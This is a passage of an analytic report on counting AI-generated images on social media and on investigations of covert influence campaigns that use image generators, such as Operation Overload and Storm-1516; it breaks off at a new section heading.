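The threat from synthetic images depends partly on how many circulate and how widely they spread. Researchers have counted them in three ways. Some run a detector, software that estimates whether an image is synthetic, on a large sample of posts. Others count the posts that fact-checkers or ordinary users have already identified as AI-generated. A few search by hand for pages that post synthetic images in bulk.

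Each method of counting synthetic images has different limitations. A detector examines every picture in the sample, including harmless ones, but it misclassifies some. Counts based on corrections by fact-checkers and users include only images that somebody noticed and thought worth correcting. Searching by hand can reveal how a page earns money, but not the overall share of synthetic images, because nobody knows how many similar pages the search missed.

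### One week of a Canadian election

The broadest recent detector count comes from *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026). Between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the 28 April vote, the researchers collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit by searching for politicians' names and election hashtags. On X, they left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which reduces spam but would also exclude an influence operation's newest accounts.

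The detector flagged 5.9 per cent of the images as synthetic. The share was 7.9 per cent on X, 3.3 per cent on Reddit and 2.2 per cent on Bluesky. The team calls all the flagged images "deepfakes", but they include memes, cartoons and decorative pictures as well as images made to look like photographs. Many of the non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays.

A vision-language model then sorted the flagged images by their apparent message. Non-political images and harmless political ones, such as jokes and symbolic illustrations, together made up 49.4 per cent. The rest attacked someone, hinted at a conspiracy, promoted a party or leader, expressed hatred of a group, or imitated a news photograph.

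Six months later the team checked how many views the posts on X had. Flagged images made up 7.9 per cent of the image posts but only 0.5 per cent of the views, so the average flagged post got about a seventeenth as many views as the average unflagged one. Politically harmful synthetic images received 0.1 per cent of all views.

These low figures may have more to do with the accounts than with the pictures. Most people who posted many synthetic images had modest followings, and accounts with large followings rarely posted any. An account with 300 followers will usually reach few people whether it posts a convincing fake or a genuine photograph. The comparison of views did not adjust for follower numbers, so it can't separate the two explanations.

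Images that imitated news photographs were less common than most other kinds, but they drew more views than any political category except the harmless one. Livernoche and colleagues concluded that the danger comes from a few credible fabrications rather than a flood of synthetic images. The view counts suggest that realism helps a false picture spread, but these pictures may have attracted attention because they seemed to show breaking news. Nobody posted cruder versions of the same scenes for comparison.

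The detector flagged 9.2 per cent of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. Part of this gap arises because right-leaning accounts posted mostly on X and left-leaning accounts mostly on Bluesky. On X alone, the shares were 9.7 and 6.5 per cent, while on Bluesky the share was slightly higher for left-leaning accounts. A language model inferred each person's leaning from their five most recent posts, but it could not classify many of them.

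### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector that misses some synthetic images makes the count too low, while one that flags some real images makes it too high. If p is the true share of synthetic images, s the share of them that the detector catches, and r the share of real images that it correctly passes, then the share it flags is

f = s · p + (1 − r) · (1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives

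p = (f − (1 − r)) / (s + r − 1)

In a test on images from the same election, the detector correctly flagged 77.9 per cent of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the real ones. A flagged share of 5.9 per cent therefore implies a true share of (0.059 − 0.008) / (0.779 − 0.008), or about 6.6 per cent.

| Platform | Flagged | Corrected share | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
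| X | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9% |
| Reddit | 3.3% | 3.2% | 23% |
| Bluesky | 2.2% | 1.8% | 36% |
| All three | 5.9% | 6.6% | 13% |

Livernoche and colleagues described their figures as underestimates. This is true for X and for the total, but the Bluesky figure is an overestimate. As with human viewers, false alarms matter more when fakes are rare, and this detector produces more false alarms than missed fakes whenever the true share of fakes is below about 3.5 per cent. Roughly one in three of the images it flags on Bluesky is not synthetic.

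The correction depends on a test of 163 synthetic images and 1,057 real ones. The published rates correspond to 127 synthetic images caught and 8 real images wrongly flagged. With so few images, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 84 per cent, which would put the overall share of synthetic images between 6.1 and 7.3 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters more for Bluesky. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, so the share there could be as low as 0.9 per cent or as high as 2.4.

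How the team chose the test images could affect the estimate more than chance does. For *OpenFake*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) examined about 2,000 randomly chosen election images by hand, using reverse image search and the accompanying text. They discarded images they couldn't classify and acknowledge that this may have removed some of the hardest fakes. The detector's 77.9 per cent detection rate therefore applies only to fakes that a careful person could identify. If the detector caught only half of all synthetic images, their true share would be about 10 per cent.

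They also removed irrelevant real pictures, such as screenshots of text and drawings. People post many of these during an election, and nobody has measured how often the detector flags them. If it flags them often, the true share is lower than 6.6 per cent.

The hand examination gives a second, rougher estimate, with 163 synthetic images among some 2,000, or about 8 per cent. That sample covered only 72 hours and may have had a different mix of platforms, but it makes a large error in the detector's total less likely.

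A detector that catches more fakes is not always better for counting them. Another detector from the same project caught 86.5 per cent of the fake images in testing but wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of the real ones. If 1.8 per cent of the images on Bluesky were synthetic, about 60 per cent of the images it flagged there would be real.

### A higher count from the United States

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, reported a higher figure for an earlier election. They studied about 2.5 million images posted on X between July and September 2024 in discussions of the American presidential race. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than a purpose-built detector, whether each image was AI-generated, and it classified 12.3 per cent as synthetic. Their separate test for text found AI-generated writing in only 1.4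 per cent of posts.

The methods used for the two elections differ too much to show that synthetic images became less common on X. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,200 synthetic and 1,200 real images and reported an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged images that are fake, and a perfect score is 1. The paper does not report how many of the errors were false alarms, which is needed to correct the measured share of synthetic images. The true share would be about 4.4 per cent if all the errors were false alarms and about 13.4 per cent if all were missed fakes.

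The test images also came from outside the election. The synthetic images were faces from older generators and pictures from DALL-E and Midjourney, many of which enthusiasts had posted to show off. The real images came from LAION, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Political feeds contain many memes, screenshots and retouched portraits, on which GPT-4o may have done worse. It gave no usable answer for 9.5 per cent of the election images, in some cases because of content moderation, and the unclassified images may have included some of the most inflammatory.

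The evidence from X suggests that roughly one in 25 to one in 7 images in these election discussions were synthetic, but it can't establish a trend.

Chen and colleagues also found that about 10 per cent of the accounts that posted images shared 80 per cent of the synthetic ones. That is about 38,000 accounts. The 10 per cent cannot refer only to the 88,000 accounts that posted at least one synthetic image, because by the published totals the other 79,000 would then have shared about 55,000 images, or fewer than one each.

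Synthetic images were therefore less concentrated among a few accounts than false news had been. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found 0.1 per cent of Twitter users shared nearly 80 per cent of the fake news during the 2016 election. Tens of thousands of accounts are far more than one covert operation would normally need, and most of them probably belong to ordinary people who like making or sharing such pictures.

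A much smaller group had unusual reach. The team ranked the active accounts by a measure that is higher for accounts that post many synthetic images and have each one reposted by many people. Of the top 128 accounts, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. Almost 83 per cent subscribed to X Premium, which gives an account's posts priority in replies and searches. The group also scored higher than other accounts on a test for automated behaviour, though the team did not check whether any of the accounts worked together.

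The share of synthetic images also depends heavily on which pictures researchers count. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and identified 7,723 AI-generated faces, or 0.052 per cent. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent would have flagged about 120,000 real pictures, so the researchers put the images through several checks. Accounts with synthetic faces tended to be newer, and Twitter suspended them more often. People had created many of these accounts in batches, a common sign of spam or coordinated messaging. Reverse image search cannot trace a generated face, so a few of these pictures may matter more to an operation than a large number of memes.

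### Posts that other users corrected

X also lets users add notes to misleading posts, and a note becomes visible to everyone only if people with differing views rate it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines 82,076 posts that received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025, and uses a language model to identify which notes mentioned AI-generated content.

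The model identified 6,024 posts with AI-generated content, or 7.3 per cent of all posts that received a note. These included video, audio and text as well as images. About 54 per cent of them, or roughly 3,260 posts, included images. Those posts made up about 4 per cent of all noted posts and about 9 per cent of noted posts with images.

Notes avoid some of a detector's errors because their writers can trace a picture to its maker or show that an event never happened. But people write notes to correct misleading posts, so the count leaves out most harmless synthetic pictures. It also misses fakes that everybody believes and fakes that few people see.

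The language model rated 77 per cent of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, compared with 62 per cent of the other misleading posts. This is weak evidence about how people reacted, since the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading. Entertainment was about twice as common a topic among the AI-generated posts, at 19 per cent. Health was much less common, perhaps because false health claims often need only a sentence and a real photograph of a doctor or a vial.

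Even so, the AI-generated posts received 40 per cent more views on average. After adjusting for topic, media type, number of followers and other differences, Drolsbach and colleagues still found that they received 12 per cent more views and 16 per cent more reposts.

The Canadian study found the opposite, but it included posts that almost nobody saw. A post usually needs some attention before anyone writes a note about it, so Drolsbach and colleagues were comparing posts that had already attracted attention. Both results can be true if most synthetic images get little attention and the few that spread do slightly better than other false posts. The accounts in the two studies also differed. Drolsbach and colleagues describe the accounts behind AI-generated posts as smaller, but they still averaged about 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the others.

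Noted posts that the model rated as moderately or highly believable received fewer likes and views than those with low ratings, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. This seems at odds with the Canadian finding that imitation news photographs did comparatively well. One possible explanation is that absurd pictures spread as entertainment and realistic ones as news, in which case quality would matter only for the realistic ones. Another is that people write fewer notes on believable fakes because they don't recognise them as fake.

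### Fact-checkers' records

Fact-checkers' archives cover a longer period than any count made with detection software. For *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), 83 trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact-checks, most of them published between 2016 and November 2023. The raters recorded whether each false claim depended on a picture or video and, for a large subset of the images, what made each one misleading.

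About 80 per cent of recent claims depended on some kind of media. Images presented in a false context were the largest group of images throughout, followed by images consisting mainly of a written claim. Altered or invented images were the smallest group. The false context was usually written on the image itself, so it spread with the image.

AI-generated images were very rare until early 2023 and then increased rapidly. By the end of the study they were nearly as common as conventional photo edits, though still only part of the smallest group. The increase began well after Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022 and coincided with a few famous fakes, such as the March 2023 image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Fact-checkers' interest rose at the same time. For a few months, each AI-generated image received far more separate fact-checks than other altered images, and then the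 difference disappeared.

The share of false claims that involved images kept falling as video grew, even after AI-generated images arrived. This is consistent with the view that people who already used misleading pictures began making some of them with generators, but does not prove it, because fact-checkers have limited staff and choose what to examine. The number of false pictures online could double without changing the number or mix of articles they publish.

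The raters accepted each fact-check as correct and counted an image as AI-generated only if the fact-checker identified it as such. Dufour and colleagues noticed images with obvious signs of AI generation that the fact-checkers had not mentioned, so the early figures are probably somewhat low.

More recent figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which gathers monthly statistics from fact-checking organisations. EDMO's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 53 is out* reported a record level of AI-generated disinformation in October 2025. Its *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) reported that 35 organisations in the European Union and Norway published 1,525 fact-checks in September 2026, of which 235 (15 per cent) concerned content created or altered with AI.

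The share was the same as in June 2026, after a drop in August. With about 1,500 articles a month, it can change by two or three points from one month to the next through chance alone, and one large news event can change the mix. The figure also includes videos, so the share for still images must be lower. If several organisations check the same viral picture, it may count several times.

The 15 per cent of fact-checks with a recorded use of AI is far more than the tiny share in early 2023, and the increase is too large to be an accident of counting. Generators have become much better and cheaper over three years, which has made synthetic content a regular part of false news in Europe, though not the usual method.

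### Spam, scams and money

Much of the synthetic material online has no political purpose. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They found the pages by searching for captions that many pages had copied, following links between pages, reading other users' complaints and watching what Facebook recommended to them.

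The pages had a median of 71,000 followers in March 2024. They posted pictures of log cabins, babies, wood carvings and Jesus, often with a caption such as "Made it with my own hands" that invited praise. One picture with that caption, of Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs, drew 209,000 reactions, comments and shares. Another page's picture of a kitchen received 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

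Some pages earned money by sending visitors to websites full of advertisements, which they linked in the first comment under the picture. Some of the articles on those websites also appeared to be AI-generated. Scam pages implied that they were selling the product in the picture, or used false profiles to get personal details from people who had commented. This supports Meier's point that criminals can use synthetic images to find victims, since someone who congratulates an AI-generated child on a cake shows scammers that they are easy to deceive.

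The operators also attracted followers by means other than the pictures. Of the 120 pages, 46 had changed their names, often from one about an unrelated subject. One was a touring band's page with about 9,400 followers until somebody took it over in December 2023, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI-generated images. It gained over 300,000 followers within about a week. DiResta and Goldstein considered such jumps suspicious, and some of the new followers were probably fake accounts.

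DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook's recommendations also helped the images reach so many people. Posts from pages that users did not follow rose from 8 per cent of what they saw in their feeds in the second quarter of 2021 to 24 per cent in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook selects these posts partly by how likely people are to react to them. The researchers' own feeds filled with similar images after they clicked on a few.

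This is a problem for Simon and Altay's argument that generators make it easier to produce pictures but not to reach an audience. If a platform gives free distribution to whatever gets reactions, an operator who can make hundreds of eye-catching pictures a day can keep trying until one succeeds. The operator needs many pictures and a sense of what people like, but not much realism. DiResta and Goldstein identified many of the images by obvious errors, such as a statue with three hands, yet these pages had large audiences.

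The argument is stronger for political images. Viewers have little reason to resist a picture of a cabin, but loyalty and suspicion can lead them to reject one that accuses a politician. Most of the pages had no evident political aim, though some with no clear sign of manipulation ran political advertisements. An operator could build an audience with harmless pictures and post political content later, or buy a page that already has an audience. The study does not show how often this happens, or whether people who followed a page for wood carvings would keep following it if it posted propaganda.

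Money can also lead people to post false news without any political aim. EDMO judged that people probably shared AI-generated videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet, and of a volcanic eruption in Indonesia, to earn money. It also blamed platforms' payment schemes for encouraging influencers to post inflammatory material. Counts of synthetic images are therefore a poor measure of covert political activity, although a flood video made for advertising revenue can mislead as many people as one made by a government.

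### What nobody has counted

The seven categories in the Canadian study describe what a post appears to say, which the study distinguishes from the poster's motive. A picture posted as a joke can become deceptive when someone else removes the caption. DiResta and Goldstein could infer a motive when a page kept linking to the same website, but they did not interview the people running the pages, and the ultimate aim of some remained unknown.

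Views and reactions do not measure how many people believed an image was real. A picture with a million views could have deceived half of its viewers or almost none of them. Many Facebook comments suggested that people thought the synthetic pictures were real, while a smaller number warned that they were not. Some of the commenters on the scam pages were themselves fake profiles.

All of these counts rely on material that was public at some point, so they exclude private messages and closed groups, where a picture may come from a relative and strangers cannot add a correction. Fact-checkers sometimes hear about such pictures from readers, but nobody outside the group can tell how many people saw them. The counts can also miss posts that a platform or user removes early. Dufour and colleagues found that links to false claims broke fastest soon after the fact-check appeared, and they expected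 the most harmful posts to disappear more often than mild ones.

The most important gap is the fakes that nobody recognises. Carefully chosen and repaired pictures are likely to be hard for both detectors and people to spot, so the overlap between what each catches probably can't provide a reliable estimate of how many both miss. That method, similar to how ecologists estimate a fish population by netting the same lake twice, would require detectors and people to make unrelated mistakes. Checking more images by hand does not solve the problem. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) annotated 500 posts from four platforms and cautioned that such judgements are inherently uncertain. At the corrected Canadian rate, 500 images would include only about 33 synthetic ones, and annotators would be most likely to miss the most convincing ones.

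Better generators can lower the counts of synthetic images because their output is harder to detect. If operators had moved from crude fakes to excellent ones since 2024, detectors and fact-checkers could have recorded fewer synthetic images while more were in circulation. The rising European figures show that this has not happened to all synthetic content, but they don't rule it out for the small number of carefully made images.

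## Investigations of covert influence campaigns

Platform counts rarely show who posted a synthetic image or why. Investigators at research groups, technology companies and government agencies try to find out by tracing the accounts, websites and money behind one campaign at a time. Their reports describe how operators use image generators, but cover only campaigns that someone has noticed.

### From a suspicious email to a sponsor

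Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign also known as Matryoshka and Storm-1679, came to light because its operators sent fake material to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to verify it. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, dates the first public findings to January 2024, when the news agency AFP and the research collective antibot4navalny described false leads that French organisations had received. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, published *Operation Overload* in June. Using messages shared by more than 20 fact-checking organisations, the company found that the campaign had targeted over 800 organisations.

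Investigators then look for accounts that behave alike. *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, linked about 300 accounts to the campaign using clues such as creation dates, stolen logos, AI voiceovers, QR codes or puzzle pieces in the pictures, and the timing of reposts. One group of suspected bots made all its reposts of a message within the same minute, while another made one a minute for hours. Identical files can also connect accounts. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) describes videos that appeared on TikTok and, unchanged, on two entertainment sites.

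Investigators can link accounts to one another without knowing who runs them. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, groups behaviour, tools and resources that seem to share an origin into an "information manipulation set", even when nobody knows who is behind it (EEAS, 2026). It describes one such set, Overload, as aligned with Russia but does not attribute it to the Russian state. Of the 540 incidents of foreign manipulation that EEAS recorded in 2025, it attributed 29 per cent to Russia and 6 per cent to China. The other 65 per cent showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks, but EEAS could not identify who had run them.

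Better evidence comes from records that operators cannot easily hide. A network of news websites called Falsos Amigos depended on a domain that a Chinese state-owned company had registered. Shared bots are weaker evidence, because different campaigns can hire the same bots. The EEAS found one bot network on X that promoted both Overload and the pro-China campaign Spamouflage, probably because both had paid the same supplier.

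Specialists can also disagree about a well-known network. EEAS does not attribute Storm-1516, which it also calls CopyCop. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, links CopyCop to Russian military intelligence. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) links Storm-1516 to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company known for running fake accounts. Such disagreements may become more common. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (The Washington Post, 2025) predicted that researchers would more often have to infer a state's involvement, as they do with Overload.

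### Which model made the picture

Some operators leave evidence of which image generator they used. The Falsos Amigos campaign used OpenAI's DALL-E to make logos and website icons, and the file names still contained the prompts. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* describes a Facebook campaign against Moldova's government in which fake profiles had portraits with DALL-E 2's visible watermark in the corner.

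Without such traces, investigators use detectors and compare pictures by eye. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert's report for WIRED, describes how CheckFirst and the London non-profit Reset Tech did both for Overload. They ran some of its images through a commercial tool, SightEngine, which gave a 99 per cent likelihood that FLUX had made them. Some of these images supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting and starting fires in Berlin and Paris. The researchers then closely reproduced the look of the pictures using prompts with phrases such as "angry Muslim men".

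The 99 per cent figure is the tool's confidence in its answer, not how often it is right. Gilbert gives no error rate for compressed pictures from Telegram or X. The reproduction shows that such pictures are easy to make, but other models might make similar ones. FLUX is still the most likely source, since there is no evidence of another model.

Neither test shows whether the operators downloaded FLUX or used a hosted version, so it is unclear whether open release made a difference in this case. Black Forest Labs told WIRED that it adds provenance metadata to help platforms identify AI content, but the researchers found none in the images they reviewed. The operators may have used a copy that didn't add metadata, though taking a screenshot would also have removed it.

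Knowing which model made an image does little to identify the operator, because anyone can use a model such as FLUX. Records from a company that hosts its model are more useful. In June 2025, OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, a campaign probably run from China, whose operators used ChatGPT to write posts.

Hosted providers also refuse some requests. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that in the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of American politicians. Most of the people making these requests were probably not covert operators, and nobody knows how many then used an open model.

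### Operation Overload's growing output

CheckFirst and Reset Tech identified 230 pieces of Overload content from July 2023 to June 2024, including pictures, videos, QR codes and fake websites. From September 2024 to May 2025 they identified 587, most of them made with the help of AI tools. The monthly average rose from about 19 to about 70. Some of the increase may have occurred because the investigators had learned what to look for. But EEAS estimated that the campaign made over 700 videos in 2025, with a peak of 20 in one day, so most of the growth is probably real.

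Most of the new material was video. The investigators counted 150 videos in roughly the first period and 367 in the second. The second period also had about 220 other items, only some of which were still pictures, since the total includes QR codes and websites. Many of the videos did not need an image generator. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) found that about 40 per cent of those from early 2025 combined apparently real footage of academics, reporters or police officers with cloned voices. Overload's growth is therefore better evidence about AI tools in general than about text-to-image models.

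FLUX let the operators depict riots in the cities they chose and control how the rioters looked. Real photographs of burning cars would have worked almost as well, but a fact-checker might have traced them to their original date and place. The campaign also spread false pictures of anti-Ukrainian graffiti. One showed a building in California with a painting of Volodymyr Zelensky tearing up the word "USAID", the American aid agency. No stock photograph shows that, though someone could use editing software to paste a drawing onto a picture of a wall.

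The operators used both AI-generated and conventionally edited images. An organisation on their mailing list examined 339 of their emails and 106 images, and its detection software classified 34 per cent of the images, or about 36, as wholly or partly AI-generated. One of these showed the American politician JD Vance as a DJ, while two conventionally edited pictures also concerned his supposed love of music. The operators altered a real photograph to show an anti-Ukrainian slogan on a building. Other pictures were genuine but had false text added over them. One accompanied a story about a Ukrainian in Poland who had lived with his mother's corpse to collect benefits, but the real case happened in Austria.

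According to Gilbert, the operators' ultimate aim with the emails was to get a real news outlet to show their material, even with the word "fake" across it. They also wanted to waste fact-checkers' time. A picture can serve both aims if it is plausible enough to need checking.

Gilbert reports that the campaign sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients after September 2024. This figure is probably a maximum that counts every recipient as having received every email. The 2025 summary of the third report in the series, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, mentions over 700 emails, and 700 emails sent to 240 recipients each would total 168,000 messages.

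### Overload's reach

The campaign's results differed between platforms.

| Platform | Audience | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| X | One video with over 4.2 million views in early 2025, otherwise little attention from real users | 20% of sampled posts in the first quarter of 2025, 73% in the second |
| TikTok | 3 million views for 13 accounts that researchers found in May 2025 | Over 90% of sampled posts in the second quarter |
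| Bluesky | Less than one like per post on average | Over 90% of sampled posts in the second quarter |
| Telegram | Over 600 channels, apparently for Russian speakers | No figure |

The successful video on X falsely claimed that USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. It spread after a well-known conspiracy account shared it, followed by other prominent accounts. None of the 134 other items ISD examined from the same three months spread widely. This fits Simon and Altay's view that the source of a story matters more than the quality of its pictures.

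The TikTok view counts are weak evidence of how many people watched Overload's videos. ISD found that some accounts had more likes than views, which usually means that somebody has inflated the numbers. Views are also cheap to buy. In a test, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, paid €252 and got 206,234 views and 17,442 fake comments. At that price, 3 million views would cost about €3,700, comments included. Nobody has shown that Overload bought its TikTok views.

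### Graphika's comparison of campaigns

Overload is one of nine campaigns that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compared in *Cheap Tricks*. The others include Doppelgänger, which imitates newspaper websites, and CopyCop, which fills invented news sites with AI-written articles. *Cheap Tricks* also examines a group of YouTube channels that used fake celebrity voices to praise India. It concludes that AI had made such campaigns faster and larger, but that the content remained poor and few real users engaged with it.

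Synthetic still images had a supporting role in most of these campaigns.

| Campaign | Message | Synthetic still images | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamouflage | Pro-China | Profile pictures | Little engagement outside its own accounts |
| Falsos Amigos | Chinese state news | Logos and icons | Little or no interaction with posts |
| Shadow Play | Pro-China | Thumbnails for videos | 120 million views but few genuine comments |
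| Sneer Review | Several opposing causes | Cartoons | No traction beyond fake accounts |
| Operation Undercut | Pro-Russia | Cartoons of Moldova's president | No traction beyond its own network |

Only the profile pictures in this table have to pass as photographs. Many of the thumbnails could have been stock pictures, and a designer could have drawn a logo quickly. The generator saved more work on the cartoons, because stock libraries don't have drawings that attack a particular politician for a particular reason. Generators can also produce symbolic scenes. In Kenya in 2024, DFRLab found an influence operation that used synthetic pictures of protesters with Russian flags to discredit real protests. DFRLab did not think the pictures were meant to look real.

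Sadek and Fulde-Hardy based their finding of low quality on their own judgement. They list broken lettering, watermarked portraits, stiff video presenters and websites that all follow the same template, but they did not test the material on an audience. CheckFirst had praised the quality of Overload's fakes in 2024. The fakes may have got worse as their number grew, or the two teams may have had different standards. A perception experiment with pictures from real campaigns could settle the question.

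The finding on reach has a similar weakness. Shadow Play's channels had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these numbers because the videos had few comments and many of those looked fake. But people often watch videos without commenting, and the public counts don't distinguish these viewers from bots.

By late 2025, people recognised only about half of the images from the best generators, even when they were looking for fakes. If the judgement that campaigns were still posting obviously flawed pictures is right, their operators were either not using the best tools available or not picking out the good results, and seem to have cared more about quantity than quality.

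### Evidence from 2026

EEAS found that AI was used in 147 of the incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27 per cent, up from 41 incidents the year before. Two years of data are not enough to show that the rise is exponential, as the foreword describes it. The figure covers any use of AI to produce or distribute content, including translation and cloned voices. EEAS does not give the share of incidents with synthetic still images, which must be lower. It warns that its sample does not represent all foreign manipulation. About 88 per cent of the recorded posts and other items came from X, partly because X's data is easier to get.

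EEAS agrees with Graphika that much of the AI material remained poor and that operators preferred quantity to quality, but it thinks AI videos impersonating real people became more convincing, especially around Moldova's election. The still images it describes were mostly illustrations. Before Germany's 2025 election, Russian accounts shared generated pictures of a country in chaos and overrun by crime. Spamouflage posted at least 50 cartoons showing the EU as subordinate to the United States. Generated pictures added something here because they could show a whole country's imagined future, which a photograph cannot.

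Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) covers three elections held within weeks of each other and calls AI essential to the influence operations in all of them. In Bangladesh, the AI material was fabricated video of people who appeared to be officials making accusations. In Colombia, 176 fake accounts posted thousands of links, roughly one a minute around the clock. Graphika's evidence for AI use in Colombia consists of fragments of computer code in the posts, which show automation but not AI. Graphika argues only that AI makes such code easier to write.

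Graphika describes synthetic still images in only one of the three votes, the election for the Tibetan parliament-in-exile. On X, 103 coordinated accounts posted AI-generated cartoons attacking candidates, while Spamouflage accounts on Tumblr published articles in English and Tibetan. The candidates are little known outside the Tibetan diaspora, so an operator would have found few existing pictures mocking them, and paying an illustrator might not have been worthwhile for such a small electorate. This is probably the clearest case of image generation making it practical to attack a new target, and the images did not need to look realistic. Graphika does not report how many people saw the cartoons.

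Storm-1516 reached far more people than Overload. Vlahčević Lisinski, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, cites a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard found 34 false claims aimed at France and Germany since January 2025, with 274 million views in total. That averages about 8 million views per claim, although the total may include repeat and artificial views. Overload made hundreds of items in a similar period with almost no success.

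EEAS calls Storm-1516 the only network it tracked that could attract real users and enter public debate, but the same report describes the impact of the network's AI videos as low. Both can be true if something other than AI video attracted the audience. The network paid influencers to spread its stories and ran hundreds of websites. It also staged videos and filmed scenes offline, including footage of polling stations for Moldova's election. Storm-1516 was the most successful network of 2025, and its main advantage over Overload was probably distribution.

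### Invented people

A fake account looks more convincing with a photo of a face, but reverse image search can expose a stolen photo. In 2019 the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com began showing a new face generated by StyleGAN each time the page loaded, and it became a popular source of profile photos for fake accounts. Diffusion models let users choose the person's age, clothes and surroundings, which the website did not, and show the same person in different places.

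Before the COP28 climate summit in late 2023, fake accounts on X promoted the summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber. Several had portraits of women in front of landmarks in the United Arab Emirates, with similar poses and mugs. DFRLab concluded that the portraits probably came from the same source or prompt, but did not identify a sponsor. It also did not identify who paid for the Moldovan Facebook campaign, although that campaign promoted a pro-Russian party.

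Meta and OpenAI attributed a covert influence campaign to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. More than 100 of the campaign's X accounts had diffusion-generated portraits. Reporters later revealed that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had funded the campaign. The ministry wanted to spread a political message, and STOIC wanted to make money.

The generator let the operators behind the STOIC portraits choose people of many ethnicities, but they carelessly reused some of the men's faces, in slightly different versions, on several accounts. DFRLab inferred from this that the pictures came from Midjourney, which makes four variations at a time. The similar faces were weak evidence of that even then, and would be weaker now that many generators can keep a face consistent. They were more useful for connecting accounts. If investigators find three versions of a man, there may be a fourth on an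 account they have not found.

In 2026 American media found hundreds of AI-generated influencers who supported Donald Trump, many in military or immigration uniforms. BizRepublic's *Blonde, fervent and fake* (2026), based on an AFP report, says that nobody knows who runs them or whether they work together. One Instagram account, which showed a female soldier posing beside Trump, gained nearly a million followers before people learned that she was synthetic and Instagram suspended it.

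No political sponsor of these accounts is known, and at least some of them exist to make money. One linked to a shop selling pro-Trump artwork for up to $500. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who co-authored the liar's dividend experiments, expects profit to be the main motive, as it was for many of the Facebook pages with pictures of cabins and wood carvings.

The soldier is also the best example here of a persona that would have been hard to build from stolen photographs. An operator would have needed many pictures of one real woman in uniform, some with the president, and she or her friends might have noticed. A generator can produce as many pictures as the operator needs. Realism may have helped the account, but an investor quoted by AFP was amazed at how many men follow influencers who are "clearly AI". Some of the soldier's followers may not have cared whether she existed, and others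 may have been bots.

### The campaigns nobody catches

Many of the clues in these investigations are mistakes, such as prompts left in file names, repeated faces and reposts within the same minute. Careful operators would avoid them, so careless campaigns are probably overrepresented among the known ones. For example, if investigators detected 80 per cent of ten careless campaigns and 10 per cent of ten careful ones, they would know of eight careless campaigns and one careful one, and might conclude that nearly all campaigns are careless when only half are.

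Some evidence does not depend on investigators spotting visible mistakes. OpenAI could find Sneer Review through its own service, and the campaign still attracted little engagement. Overload's operators deliberately contacted fact-checkers, so poor images did not expose them. A leak from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, described plans for sophisticated AI-driven campaigns, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had not seen convincing evidence of one in operation. These cases make it less likely that campaigns appear to have low quality and small audiences only because of how investigators search, but there are too few to rule that out.

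ISD recommends reporting on Overload in future only if it attracts real users, changes its tactics or reveals patterns that would help people recognise its content. This is sensible because the operators want publicity, but it may increasingly skew the published record towards the unusual cases that succeeded.

Investigators can study only the campaigns that are discovered, which probably skews the evidence on image quality more than the evidence on reach. A campaign that reaches millions of people gives many of them a chance to notice something odd, but one with excellent pictures and a small audience may never attract an investigator. A large audience does not guarantee early discovery, though, as the synthetic soldier's following shows. People can also expose a picture as fake without learning who made it, and the picture then never enters the record of covert campaigns.

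## Fabricated pictures in elections, disasters and wars

Fact-checkers often expose a synthetic picture without finding a covert campaign behind it. A news site made one widely shared fake from October 2026 and had labelled it as AI-generated, and nobody has traced the maker of the most famous fake of 2023. Reports on such incidents record how a picture spread and who believed it, which experiments and counts of fakes mostly cannot show.

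### The Pentagon explosion of May 2023

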